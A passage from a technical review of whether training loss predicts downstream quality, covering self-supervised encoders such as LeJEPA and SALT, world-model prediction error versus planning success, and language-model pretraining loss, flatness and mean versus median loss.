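The change between 200 and 500 epochs may have occurred because models with long contexts usually take longer to train. At 200 epochs, some of them may have had a high loss and a high error because they hadn't finished training. With more training, they could use the extra context to lower the loss, though it didn't help them tell speech sounds apart.

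Robertson and Dunbar suggest another reason for the disagreement. The loss depends on both the encoder and the predictor, but researchers discard the predictor before testing the encoder. A better predictor can therefore lower the loss without improving the embeddings. The same could happen in a JEPA, which also has a separate predictor.

### A loss that penalises collapse

LeJEPA, the method of Balestriero and LeCun, adds a penalty for collapse:

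L = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

The prediction loss compares several crops of each image by measuring the squared distance between each crop's embedding and the average embedding of the largest crops. SIGReg projects the embeddings of a batch onto many random directions and measures how far the distribution along each direction is from a standard Gaussian. If every image has the same embedding, the prediction loss is zero but the distribution along every direction is a single point, so the SIGReg penalty is large. Shrinking all the embeddings also raises the penalty, because a standard Gaussian has a variance of 1.

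Balestriero and LeCun prove that if embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, a linear probe will have a larger error on some tasks than it would if the same total variance were spread evenly. So besides preventing collapse, the penalty favours embeddings that should suit a wide range of tasks, which is another reason to expect this loss to track transfer.

The Spearman correlation between training loss and linear-probe accuracy was about −0.85 across encoders trained with different learning rates, numbers of epochs, values of λ and other settings. For normally distributed data, a correlation of this size means that in about 17% of pairs, the encoder with the lower loss also has the lower accuracy.

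They raised it to nearly 0.99, equivalent to about 4% of pairs, by dividing each loss by a power of λ:

adjusted loss = L / λ^α, with α ≈ 0.4

The adjustment makes losses with different values of λ easier to compare. Suppose one run has a loss of 0.020 with λ = 0.02, and another has a loss of 0.030 with λ = 0.08. The first has the lower loss, but the adjusted losses are 0.096 and 0.082, so the second ranks higher. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking of runs with the same λ, because it divides their losses by the same number.

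Balestriero and LeCun used labels to choose the exponent, computing the correlation with test accuracy for a range of values and finding that it was highest at around 0.4. They say that the adjusted loss lets researchers choose models without labels, but that is true only if 0.4 also works on data that played no part in choosing it. A single number can't be tuned very closely to the results, and they report that 0.4 worked for several datasets and models. A stricter test would fix the exponent at 0.4 in advance and try it on a new dataset. Until that is done, the unadjusted correlation of 0.85 is the better estimate of how well the loss works without labels.

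Both correlations may also be too optimistic for everyday use, because they cover runs of different lengths and with good and bad learning rates. Runs with similar accuracy are much harder to rank. When Balestriero and LeCun varied the batch size, the embedding size and the details of SIGReg for one large model, its accuracy stayed between about 72% and 76%.

### A frozen teacher

Li and colleagues at Apple make the loss more informative in a different way. Their method, SALT, first trains a teacher to reconstruct the missing pixels of videos. It then freezes the teacher and trains a student to predict the teacher's embeddings of the hidden regions, using the same loss as V-JEPA. The student can no longer lower the loss by changing the targets, and a constant output would fit those targets badly.

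For students with the same teacher, the student's training loss explained almost all the variation in accuracy between checkpoints (R² = 0.951). Results with two other teachers were similar. SALT's average accuracy was also 2.3 points higher than that of V-JEPA 2, a newer version of V-JEPA, when both used the same data and number of training steps.

The R² is weaker evidence than it seems if many of the checkpoints come from the same runs. It also applies only to students that share a teacher. Different teachers produce different targets, so a student may have a lower loss just because its teacher's embeddings are easier to predict. In the extreme case, every student of a collapsed teacher could reach a loss of zero.

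Choosing the teacher therefore remains a problem. Li and colleagues found that neither the teacher's loss nor RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions its embeddings use, predicted how good its students would be. A larger teacher wasn't always better either, since the best 300-million-parameter student had a teacher of its own size.

### Is preventing collapse enough?

LeJEPA and SALT suggest that the loss becomes informative once collapse no longer lowers it. This doesn't require a fixed target, since the targets in LeJEPA change throughout training. But neither a fixed target nor a penalty for collapse is sufficient. The EEG encoders, the chemistry models and the BEST-RQ speech models had fixed targets, yet worse encoders had lower losses in some comparisons. The contrastive speech models had a loss that penalised collapse, but they showed signs of the same problem after longer training.

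Preventing collapse removes one way an encoder can lower its loss without learning anything useful, but what the encoder learns late in training still may not help with a particular task. For example, it may lower its loss by learning rare symbols in molecular notation when the task depends on something it learned much earlier.

The evidence for LeJEPA and SALT comes mainly from their developers. Xie and Alanwar, of the Technical University of Munich, independently confirmed SALT's finding that students can do better than their frozen teacher. Their teacher reached 61.4% accuracy, and its students reached 67.3% and 68.8%. This result doesn't show how well the loss ranks different runs. *VISReg*, described in the first section, reported an almost perfect match between loss and accuracy, but only within a single run.

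A direct test would train the same configurations with a moving teacher, with a frozen teacher and with SIGReg, then measure how well the final losses rank the encoders in each case. It would need several seeds per configuration and runs long enough to show whether performance declines late in training.

In the meantime, the chemistry study recommends using a small labelled validation set from the task itself to test checkpoints during pretraining. This takes far fewer labels than training an encoder from scratch. The final accuracy should then come from a separate test set, because the score used to choose a checkpoint is likely to be too high, as with Atom-L's 59.05%.

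## Prediction error and planning success in world models

Researchers also train encoders as part of world models. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. The state might be the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, or the embedding of a camera image. With a good world model, a robot's controller can compare actions without trying them.

Most of the controllers in this section plan with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws several hundred random action sequences, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, and scores the outcomes, for example by their distance from a goal. It keeps roughly the best tenth, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this several times. It then carries out the start of the best sequence, observes the actual result, and plans again.

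Engineers usually judge a world model by its one-step prediction error, which they can compute from recorded data. Measuring how well a planner performs using the model takes many complete trials in the environment.

The term "objective mismatch" for the gap between these two measures comes from Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They write the two objectives as

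Training: choose weights θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Planning: choose actions a_t, …, a_{t+T} to maximise E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]

The first sum is over recorded steps, where action aᵢ in state sᵢ led to state s′ᵢ. It is the log-likelihood of the recorded next states, so its negative is a loss like a language model's cross-entropy. The second sum is over future steps that the model predicts, and r is the reward at each step. The reward doesn't appear in the training objective, so an error that ruins the plan raises the loss no more than an equally large error that doesn't affect the plan.

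### Likelihood and reward in simple control tasks

Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They measured likelihood on three kinds of data: high-reward expert trajectories, trajectories recorded while a controller was learning, and data spread over the whole range of possible states.

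On expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to lead to higher reward, though with many exceptions. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the possible states, and neither task showed a clear trend on the datasets with the broadest coverage. When a controller balances the pole well, the pole rarely reaches extreme angles, so the model's accuracy at those angles has little effect on reward.

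They also tracked cartpole models through training on the widest dataset. For models that predict a probability distribution, the reward peaked at a very different epoch from the one with the lowest validation loss. After 500 epochs, the loss was still falling slowly, but the reward had already dropped.

Lambert and colleagues then searched for a model with high likelihood and low reward. They started from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its weights. The search lowered the reward to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood on validation data improved slightly. Like the noisy mixture of image generators, this model shows that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee good results, though it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

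### Further training on PushT

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) tested whether the mismatch also affects models that predict embeddings. They used LeWorldModel, a 15-million-parameter JEPA trained with a prediction loss and the SIGReg penalty described in the previous section. They took released models for three simulated tasks and trained each for five more epochs with three seeds.

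The model's loss depends on the scale of its embeddings, so they also measured errors in physical terms. They fitted a decoder to turn the embeddings of real images into quantities such as a block's position and angle, then froze the decoder and applied it to the predicted embeddings. The one-step error is the squared error of these decoded predictions, with the squared error for each quantity divided by that quantity's variance.

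In PushT, an agent has to push a block into a target position. The table gives averages over the three training seeds. The last column covers only episodes in which the block starts in a place that was rare in the training data.

| Extra epochs | One-step error (× 10⁻³) | Planning success, all starts (%) | Planning success, rare starts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.336 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 2.268 | 94.4 | 89.2 |
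| 2 | 2.109 | 93.6 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 2.071 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 2.026 | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| 5 | 2.013 | 94.7 | 87.5 |

The first epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 points. The error kept falling in every run after that, but success barely changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

Including the starting model changes the correlation to −0.88. This is the outlier problem described in the section on rank correlations, and it is worse here because all three runs share the same starting model, which is therefore counted three times. Cheung and He report this correlation but don't rely on it.

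Success on PushT started at 90%, so there may have been little room for improvement. To check this, the researchers divided the workspace into an 8 × 8 grid and counted how often the block appeared in each cell in the training data. Attempts starting in the rarest cells succeeded only 80% of the time before the extra training. That rose to 89.2% after one epoch and then stopped improving, even though more than a tenth of these attempts still failed. A lack of room for improvement therefore doesn't explain the flat results, but there were only 40 such attempts for the starting model and 120 for each later epoch.

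The correlation of −0.010 is too weak as evidence to establish that lower error had stopped helping. The fifteen checkpoints come from only three runs, and even if they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.52 to +0.51. The error also fell much less after the first epoch than during it. If success had kept rising by the same amount per unit of error reduction as in the first epoch, it would have gained only about one more point, too little for this experiment to detect. Prediction error was still of little use for choosing among these checkpoints, which all had about the same planning success.

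TwoRoom, in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door, provides stronger evidence. Further training reduced the one-step error by 93%, but planning success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). The released model failed in about 15% of attempts, so its success rate could have risen by much more than three points. On the third task, moving a cube with a robot arm, the model's predictions were worse than assuming that everything keeps its current speed. Nearly all the measured error came from the decoder, so this task provides little evidence about the predictor.

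### Noise and a missing control

Cheung and He also evaluated the starting models repeatedly, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Success ranged from 84% to 96% on PushT, from 82% to 88% on TwoRoom, and from 58% to 84% on the cube task. A researcher who tested two versions of the cube model once each could therefore find a large improvement where there was none. Cheung and He used the same evaluation seeds for every version to reduce this noise.

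One-step prediction error on TwoRoom fell by 92% when a loss was added to train the encoder to represent physical quantities such as position. But in a control experiment, training for the same number of epochs without that loss reduced the error by 93%, so the improvement came from the extra training. Planning success didn't differ detectably between models trained with and without the added loss on any task.

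### Why a smaller error can lead to a worse choice

Cheung and He didn't test why lower prediction error doesn't always come with better planning. One possible reason is that a planner has to compare actions, while the loss measures how accurately the model predicts each outcome separately.

Suppose a robot should push a block as far as possible and can choose between two actions. These invented models predict how far each would move the block:

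| | Action A (cm) | Action B (cm) | Mean squared error | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 10 | 9 | | A |
| Model 1 | 15 | 14 | 25 | A |
| Model 2 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 0.36 | B |

Model 1 is wrong by 5 cm in the same direction for both actions, so it still predicts the difference between them correctly. Model 2 is wrong by only 0.6 cm for each action, so its mean squared error is about 70 times smaller. But its two errors are in opposite directions, which makes B look better and leads to the wrong choice.

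Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate these two kinds of error. Let z_j be the true outcome of action j, p_j the predicted one, and z̄ and p̄ their averages over the actions. Then

average ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the common error, shared by all the actions. The second is the action-specific error, which affects how the actions compare. Model 1 has a common error of 25 and an action-specific error of 0. For Model 2, these are 0 and 0.36.

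A common error is harmless in this example because the robot only wants to push as far as possible. If it had to push the block exactly 12 cm, action A would still be better, since it misses by 2 cm and B by 3 cm. Model 1 predicts misses of 3 cm and 2 cm, so it would now choose B. Min and colleagues show that when a planner scores outcomes by squared distance from a goal, a common error d changes the comparison between actions i and j by

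2⟨d, p_i − p_j⟩

If a model makes the same error in predicting the outcomes of two actions, the error doesn't affect the choice between them when it is at right angles to the difference between the predicted outcomes. For example, predicting that a block will end up too far north by the same amount after either push doesn't affect a choice between pushing it east and pushing it west.

A collapsed encoder is the extreme case, because its prediction error is zero but all actions appear to have the same outcome. When Min and colleagues removed the penalty that prevents collapse in LeWorldModel, the prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000 and planning success fell on every task. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* that the planner's cost for the worst random plan was normally 3 to 30 times its cost for the best, but only about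 1.005 times without the penalty. Success fell from 49% to 2% on PushT and from 98% to 41% on TwoRoom.

### Which part of the error falls during training

Min and colleagues measured both kinds of error in LeWorldModel over ten training epochs. They restored the simulator to the same starting state 300 times, ran a different sequence of actions each time, and compared the true outcomes with the model's predictions. They repeated this for 64 starting states per task. The table shows the changes in error from the first epoch to the tenth, relative to how much the true outcomes differed.

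| Task | Total error | Common error | Action-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | −82% | −88% | −22% |
| TwoRoom | −68% | −75% | −30% |
| Cube | −28% | −32% | −1% |

Most of the improvement was in the common error. On PushT, total error dropped by a large amount, but the rank correlation between the planner's scores and the real outcomes rose only from 0.06 to 0.19. The correlation didn't change detectably on the other two tasks. Each task had only one training run, so other runs might behave differently.

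The correlations also show where the planner loses information. When Min and colleagues replaced the predicted embeddings on PushT with embeddings of the real outcomes, the correlation at the end of training was 0.63. The embeddings therefore contained much of the information needed to rank the actions, but the predictions lost it. On the cube task, the correlation was close to zero even with the real outcomes, so better predictions alone couldn't have helped.

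The planner still succeeded in about 64% of attempts on the cube task. The correlations may be low partly because Min and colleagues took all the action sequences from the end of the planner's search, where they were probably much alike. Similar sequences are harder to rank, as are similar training runs.

In a larger experiment, they corrected one part of the error at a time in four other types of world model, on four tasks with 256 new starts each. The common part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. But in six of those 14, correcting only the action-specific part improved the ranking and the selected plans more than correcting only the common part, even though it left a larger total error. Correcting only the common part did not work significantly better in any of the 16.

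This is good evidence that the larger part of the error can matter less for planning, but it doesn't show that the common part is always unimportant. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the common part gave better results on PushT and on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm. Correcting the action-specific part also uses more information, because it requires the true outcome of every sequence, while correcting the common part requires only the average outcome.

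Squared error can also favour a model that underestimates the differences between actions. Let g be the size of the predicted differences divided by the size of the true ones, and let c be the cosine similarity between them, which shows how well their directions agree. Relative to the true differences, the action-specific error is

Q = 1 + g² − 2gc

If the directions agree poorly, with c = 0.3, predicting differences of the right size gives Q = 1.4. Shrinking the predicted differences to 30% of the right size lowers Q to 0.91, the lowest possible value for this c. The loss improves even though the model is no better at identifying the better action.

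Min and colleagues found this in models they trained further on PushT with a squared-error loss. For predictions 20 steps ahead, g fell from 0.71 to 0.25 and the action-specific error also fell, while the agreement in direction didn't change detectably. Planning success dropped by 6.6 points (interval 1.4 to 12.0). The fall in g may not have caused this drop, since it was measured 20 steps ahead and the models were trained on only five.

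### Errors that don't affect the plan

Prediction error can also be misleading because some parts of the state don't matter for the task. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests this in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key. The other six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random.

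The experiment used 55 models of the grid world. Forty-eight were made by adding different amounts of noise to its true rules, and the other seven were trained on data. Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. Planning reached the goal in 97% of attempts with the first, which had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, and in 37% with the second, which had most of its noise in the relevant ones. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers.

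The second correlation is strong largely because of the experiment's design. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the others can't affect it, and 48 of the 55 models differ only in the location and amount of noise. Among the seven trained models, each kind of error had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so models with larger errors tended to do better. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support using either measure to choose a trained model.

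The trained models failed in ways that an average error does not show. One was trained on random movements, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent picked up the key, the model predicted a probability of only 0.19 that the agent was carrying it. The planner treated the door as passable only if that probability was at least 0.5, so the agent never reached the goal.

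Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the task, a colour that had been irrelevant in the first determined which of two places was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise in the colour succeeded in 97% of attempts at the first task but only 82% at the second. A world model meant for many tasks therefore has no single set of errors that matter for decisions.

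### Short and long plans

The distance to the goal can also change which model looks best. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) independently reimplemented LeWorldModel for TwoRoom and compared two of his own models with the released one. The goals were places the agent had reached 25 or 100 frames after the starting frame in recorded episodes. Prediction errors are relative to those of a baseline that predicts no movement.

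| Model | One-step error | Success, 25 frames (%) | Success, 100 frames (%) | Input frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78 | 80 | 1 |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84 | 14 | 3 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94 | 26 | 3 |

For nearby goals, models with lower prediction error succeeded more often. For distant goals, the model with the largest error had by far the highest success rate. Each rate comes from 50 attempts, so chance can't explain a gap as large as 80% against 14%. With a limit of 50 steps instead of 150, the two more accurate models tended to overshoot and finished farther from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random.

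The comparison can't show that better predictions caused the overshooting. The model that did well on distant goals was also the only one that received a single frame as input, and each model was trained only once. Singh suggests that a more accurate model might lead the planner to choose more extreme actions, but he didn't test this. The agreement for nearby goals is weak evidence too, because if error and success were unrelated, three models would still fall into that order one time in six.

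Singh also found that the validation loss can be wrong. One layer of his model rescales its inputs using statistics stored during training, and these had become out of date. The corrected model's validation loss was 4.60 when it used the stored statistics and 0.015 when it calculated new ones for each batch. In an earlier run, the checkpoint chosen for having the lowest validation loss was the one with the most accurate stored statistics, which wasn't necessarily the best model.

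### Choosing a checkpoint for LunarLander

World models can become much worse for planning while their loss improves. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained world models on 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They saved a checkpoint every five epochs and tested each with a planner on 20 landing attempts. In one run, the average score peaked at +153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving.

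Such collapses were common but unpredictable. Five of eight runs collapsed, though the runs differed only in their seed. With the same seed, a run collapsed on one type of graphics card, ending with an average score of −32, but not on another, where it ended at +158.

In earlier versions of the paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that a new measure could identify good checkpoints without running the planner. The measure estimates how much of what the model uses to predict reward also affects the observations it predicts. Its correlation with the planner's score was −0.71 in the first run but as high as +0.79 in other runs, and they withdrew the claim.

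They then tested 27 other measures as alternatives, each summarised in four ways. None of the 108 candidates passed a permutation test that allowed for the number of attempts. The best had a correlation of 0.82 in absolute value with the planner's results, but only −0.17 and −0.09 on twelve new runs. This shows how trying many metrics on a few runs produces correlations that don't hold on new ones.

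Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that measures based on recorded data may not detect the problem because the planner's actions lead to states that differ from the recorded ones. A rare event can also determine the score. A crash subtracts 100 points, but when the models ran 25 steps ahead to a recorded crash, they predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. This underestimate occurred in both healthy and collapsing runs, so it doesn't explain why only some collapsed.

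### Possible remedies

One approach is to make the loss depend on what matters for the task. Lambert and colleagues gave each training example a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from an ideal trajectory. On cartpole, this improved the reward when training data was scarce, but the results became more variable with more data. The method also requires an ideal trajectory, which engineers don't usually have before solving the task.

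Value-aware losses penalise errors in the value of the next state, meaning the total reward a controller can expect from there:

(V(ŝ′) − V(s′))²

where s′ is the true next state and ŝ′ the predicted one. Such a loss ignores distractions, because they don't change the value. It doesn't solve the problem of common errors, however. If the value of pushing the block is the distance it moves, Model 1 still has a loss of 25 and Model 2 a loss of 0.36. The loss also needs a good estimate of V, and a model trained for one task may ignore information that another task needs.

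Weighting the loss by relevance can make planning worse. In the grid world, giving the relevant numbers more weight lowered success from 75% to 35%, and leaving out the irrelevant ones lowered it to 4%. That last model had the smallest error of all the trained models, but its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. Giving more weight to the moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door produced the most successful trained model, at 79%, but the improvement over 75% is within the noise. Wang, Fan and Huang also tried and failed to estimate relevance from data.

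Other researchers keep the prediction loss and add terms that make the embeddings more useful for choosing actions. Wang, Zuo and colleagues added two small networks to LeWorldModel during training. One is trained to identify the action that connects two consecutive embeddings, and the other to predict the next action from the current and goal embeddings. The team also measured how well the planner's scores ranked 64 random plans by their real outcomes.

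| Training on PushT | Rank correlation with real outcomes | Planning success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 49.3 |
| With the first addition | 0.42 | 64.0 |
| With both additions | 0.41 | 92.7 |

This is the most promising result among the remedies, but Cheung and He measured 90% for the released LeWorldModel on the same task, so the 49.3% baseline is low. Part of the gain may come from faster training and might shrink if both models trained for longer. The figures average three evaluation seeds, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

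Min and colleagues found no such gain. They trained LeWorldModel further with six objectives on four tasks, using three seeds, and ran the planner for three of the objectives. One objective reduced the action-specific error on Reacher by 8%, but planning success changed by −2.3 points (interval −8.1 to +3.5). Neither of the new objectives they tested with the planner improved success detectably over ordinary further training on any task. However, they had frozen the encoder, so the new objectives couldn't improve the embeddings, as Wang, Zuo and colleagues had set out to do.

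The rank correlation in the table could replace prediction error, but it reflected the improvement from the first addition and not the much larger one from the second. Computing it also requires a simulator that can return to the same state and try dozens of plans, and anyone with such a simulator can usually run the planner as well.

Running the planner remains the most reliable test. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a few trials for each checkpoint, which is enough to notice a collapse like those in LunarLander. Detecting small differences takes far more trials. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 92%, each model needs about 3,200 independent attempts. Testing both models on the same starting states and random seeds can reduce that number.

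## Pretraining loss and later performance in language models

A finished language model is easier to test than a world model, because it only has to answer a set of questions, while testing a world model requires running a planner through many complete trials. Deciding when to test a language model is harder, because after pretraining it on a large collection of general text, developers usually train it further on narrower data before anyone uses it. A low pretraining loss is useful to them only if it goes with good results after those later stages.

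### Models trained on the same data

The case for the loss is strong when models differ only in size and in how long they trained. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser and architecture. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. At the same loss, the three sizes had about the same scores. The rank correlation between raw loss and score was −0.947 or stronger on ten of the benchmarks, −0.80 on MMLU and −0.83 on C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions. (Negative values mean agreement here.)

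Loss and benchmark scores both improve with training, so checkpoints from three runs would give strong correlations in any case. Du and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by comparing only finished models. They trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On each benchmark, the models' scores plotted against loss again fell largely on one curve, whatever the model size.

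On four benchmarks (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), though, loss did not predict scores until it fell below about 2.2. Above that value, every model did about as well as random guessing. The 28 smaller models all scored close to chance, so differences in their loss had no visible effect on their scores.

The loss also predicts quality fairly well when engineers fine-tune one model in slightly different ways. The strongest and weakest correlations that O'Neill and colleagues found between held-out loss and judged quality, given in the first section, both come from Qwen3-8B. The correlation was −0.88 when they trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) and −0.38 when they trained all the weights. The second correlation is probably weaker because the eight runs that trained all the weights had very similar losses on two of the four datasets, where the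 correlation was close to zero.

Neither study changed the pretraining data, the optimiser or the architecture within a comparison. Most of the reversals below appear when one of these three things changes or a new stage of training begins.

### Equal loss and flat minima

Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in accuracy on later tasks, so the loss alone doesn't determine performance. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the study held the pretraining loss fixed and changed the solution in three ways: by continuing to train, by using a larger model and by using a different training algorithm. This resembles the rotation argument for autoencoders, except that here the solutions differ in how well they transfer rather than in what their latent variables mean.

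Liu and colleagues explain the difference by flatness. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. If we then add independent random noise with variance σ² to every weight, the loss rises on average by about

½ σ² tr(H)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. A minimum with a small trace is flat. With σ = 0.01, a trace of 100 gives a rise of 0.005 and a trace of 400 a rise of 0.02, even if both models started with the same loss. Training on small random batches makes each step noisy, and the theory is that this noise steers the weights towards flat minima. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch strengthens the effect. Flat solutions should then transfer better to new tasks.

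O'Neill and colleagues tested whether flatness helps predict a model's quality beyond what its loss predicts. They measured flatness by the trace, which they estimated from the squared gradients of the model's own sampled tokens. This estimate is valid for a model that fits its data well. Across nine base models, before any fine-tuning, this measure of flatness had a correlation of −0.90 with judged quality, compared with −0.35 for loss. But the larger models were also flatter, and after correcting for size, the correlation for flatness fell to about −0.15.

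They then compared 220 fine-tuned versions of two models, which removes the effect of size. Flatness predicted quality less well than loss in all four combinations of model and fine-tuning method, and in one the flatter versions tended to be worse. Among pairs whose losses were within 0.01 of each other, the flatter version did better in 57% to 77% of pairs. The 77% comes from 17 of 22 pairs, with a reported p-value of 0.008. That value is one-sided and treats the pairs as independent, though the same run may appear in several of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

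Flatness may matter more for keeping a model's existing abilities than for learning new ones. O'Neill and colleagues also tested their models on IFEval, a benchmark of general instruction-following that the fine-tuning did not target. They compared four checkpoints trained with the usual optimiser, AdamW, and four trained with a newer one, Muon. The flatness measure had a correlation of −0.71 with IFEval scores, compared with −0.36 for loss. With eight independent runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to be significant, and neither does. Muon gave flatter models and better IFEval scores on all four datasets, but it may have improved the scores through something other than flatness. When they varied the number of epochs instead, sharper models tended to score higher on the task they had trained for and slightly lower on IFEval.

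These results don't refute Liu and colleagues, whose claim concerns models that reach the same pretraining loss by different routes. O'Neill and colleagues point out that varying the learning rate and batch size of a fine-tuning run doesn't reproduce that experiment. But the results do mean that flatness isn't yet a reliable tie-breaker for an engineer choosing between fine-tuning runs.

### A wide model and a deep one

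Changing the architecture can also improve performance without lowering the training loss. The first section described two language models from *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*. The wide one, with 128 layers, had the lower training loss, but the deep one, with 512 layers that are half as wide, did better on the harder benchmarks.

The comparison appears to rest on one run of each model, so it can't show how much the results would change with another seed. The runs also used different learning rates, 0.006 for the deep model and 0.003 for the wide one. At 0.006, the deep model's average over all benchmarks was 52.3, about level with the wide model's. In a separate experiment in the same paper, training the deep model at 0.003 lowered that average to 49.4 and its GSM-8K score from 38.1 to 31.1. At that rate, the model with the lower loss might well have scored higher on both. The result is a counterexample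 to the idea that lower loss always means better scores, but it can't show that deep models generally do better than their loss suggests.

### What an average over tokens hides

Pretraining loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, while a benchmark question may depend on only a few. Du and colleagues write the probability of the correct answer y to a question x as exp(−ℓ(y|x)), where ℓ(y|x) is the loss on the answer alone. A model's average loss on general text can fall without changing this probability.

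Two invented models show how much an average can hide. Both read the same ten tokens, eight common words and two names.

| | Loss on each common word | Loss on each name | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Model Q | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The mean losses are equal, but Model P gives the eight common words a joint probability of e⁻⁴, or 0.018, which is about 25 times as high as Model Q's. For the two names, Model Q's joint probability is about 25 times as high as Model P's. Model P would probably write smoother text, and Model Q would be better at questions about who did what.

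Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of difference in *When Mean CE Fails*. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. For some students, they kept only the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one. If K is five and those tokens hold 80% of the teacher's probability, rescaling raises each token's probability by a quarter. When the real next token is one of the five, a student that matches the new targets has a loss about 0.22 lower than one that matches the teacher's original probabilities, but its loss is very high when the next token is any other.

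All the models had about 34 million parameters and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 200 continuations from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 2.00 |
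| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 2.06 |

Ranking the four students by mean loss exactly reverses their order by rating, while ranking them by median loss reproduces it. The best and worst students differ by 0.145 points (95% interval 0.06 to 0.24), but this interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, not the training seed. The top-5 student's lead over the teacher is too small to be sure of.

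Guo and colleagues also compared three checkpoints from each of these five runs. Over the 15 checkpoints, the rank correlation with the ratings was −0.19 for mean loss and −0.91 for median loss. For six models trained in the ordinary way, with different sizes and learning rates, the correlation for mean loss was −0.98. Mean loss tracked the ratings poorly only where distillation had lowered the loss on most tokens and raised it on a few.

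The sampling method may explain part of the result. At each step of a story, every model chose only from its 40 most likely tokens, so a student's very low probabilities for rare tokens had little effect on its text. A top-5 student also concentrates its probability on a few tokens, which works much like a less random sampling setting. Its advantage might shrink if each model used its own best sampling setting.

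The median can also mislead. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one guess and is right slightly more than half the time, its median loss is near zero however badly it does on the remaining tokens. A second experiment by Guo and colleagues shows a milder version of the problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the same questions. Between epochs 4 and 12, the mean loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346, while accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%. Many of the highest losses came from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model predicted a question mark instead of the answer.

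Across the 12 epochs, the failure rate had a correlation of +0.84 with median loss but only +0.27 with mean loss. Yet mean loss was lowest at epoch 4, when accuracy was near its best, while median loss was lowest at epoch 12. An engineer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest median loss would have lost three points of accuracy. The high correlation probably comes from the first few epochs, when median loss and failures both dropped quickly. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the mean, median and 95th percentile together, and looking more closely whenever these measures rank models differently.

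### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

The comparisons so far have mostly been between the loss and test results of the same finished model. But developers often choose a pretrained model to train it further, and the model that is best before that training may not be best after it.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied one setting of the optimiser. After each ordinary update, weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly:

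θ_new = θ′ − γλθ

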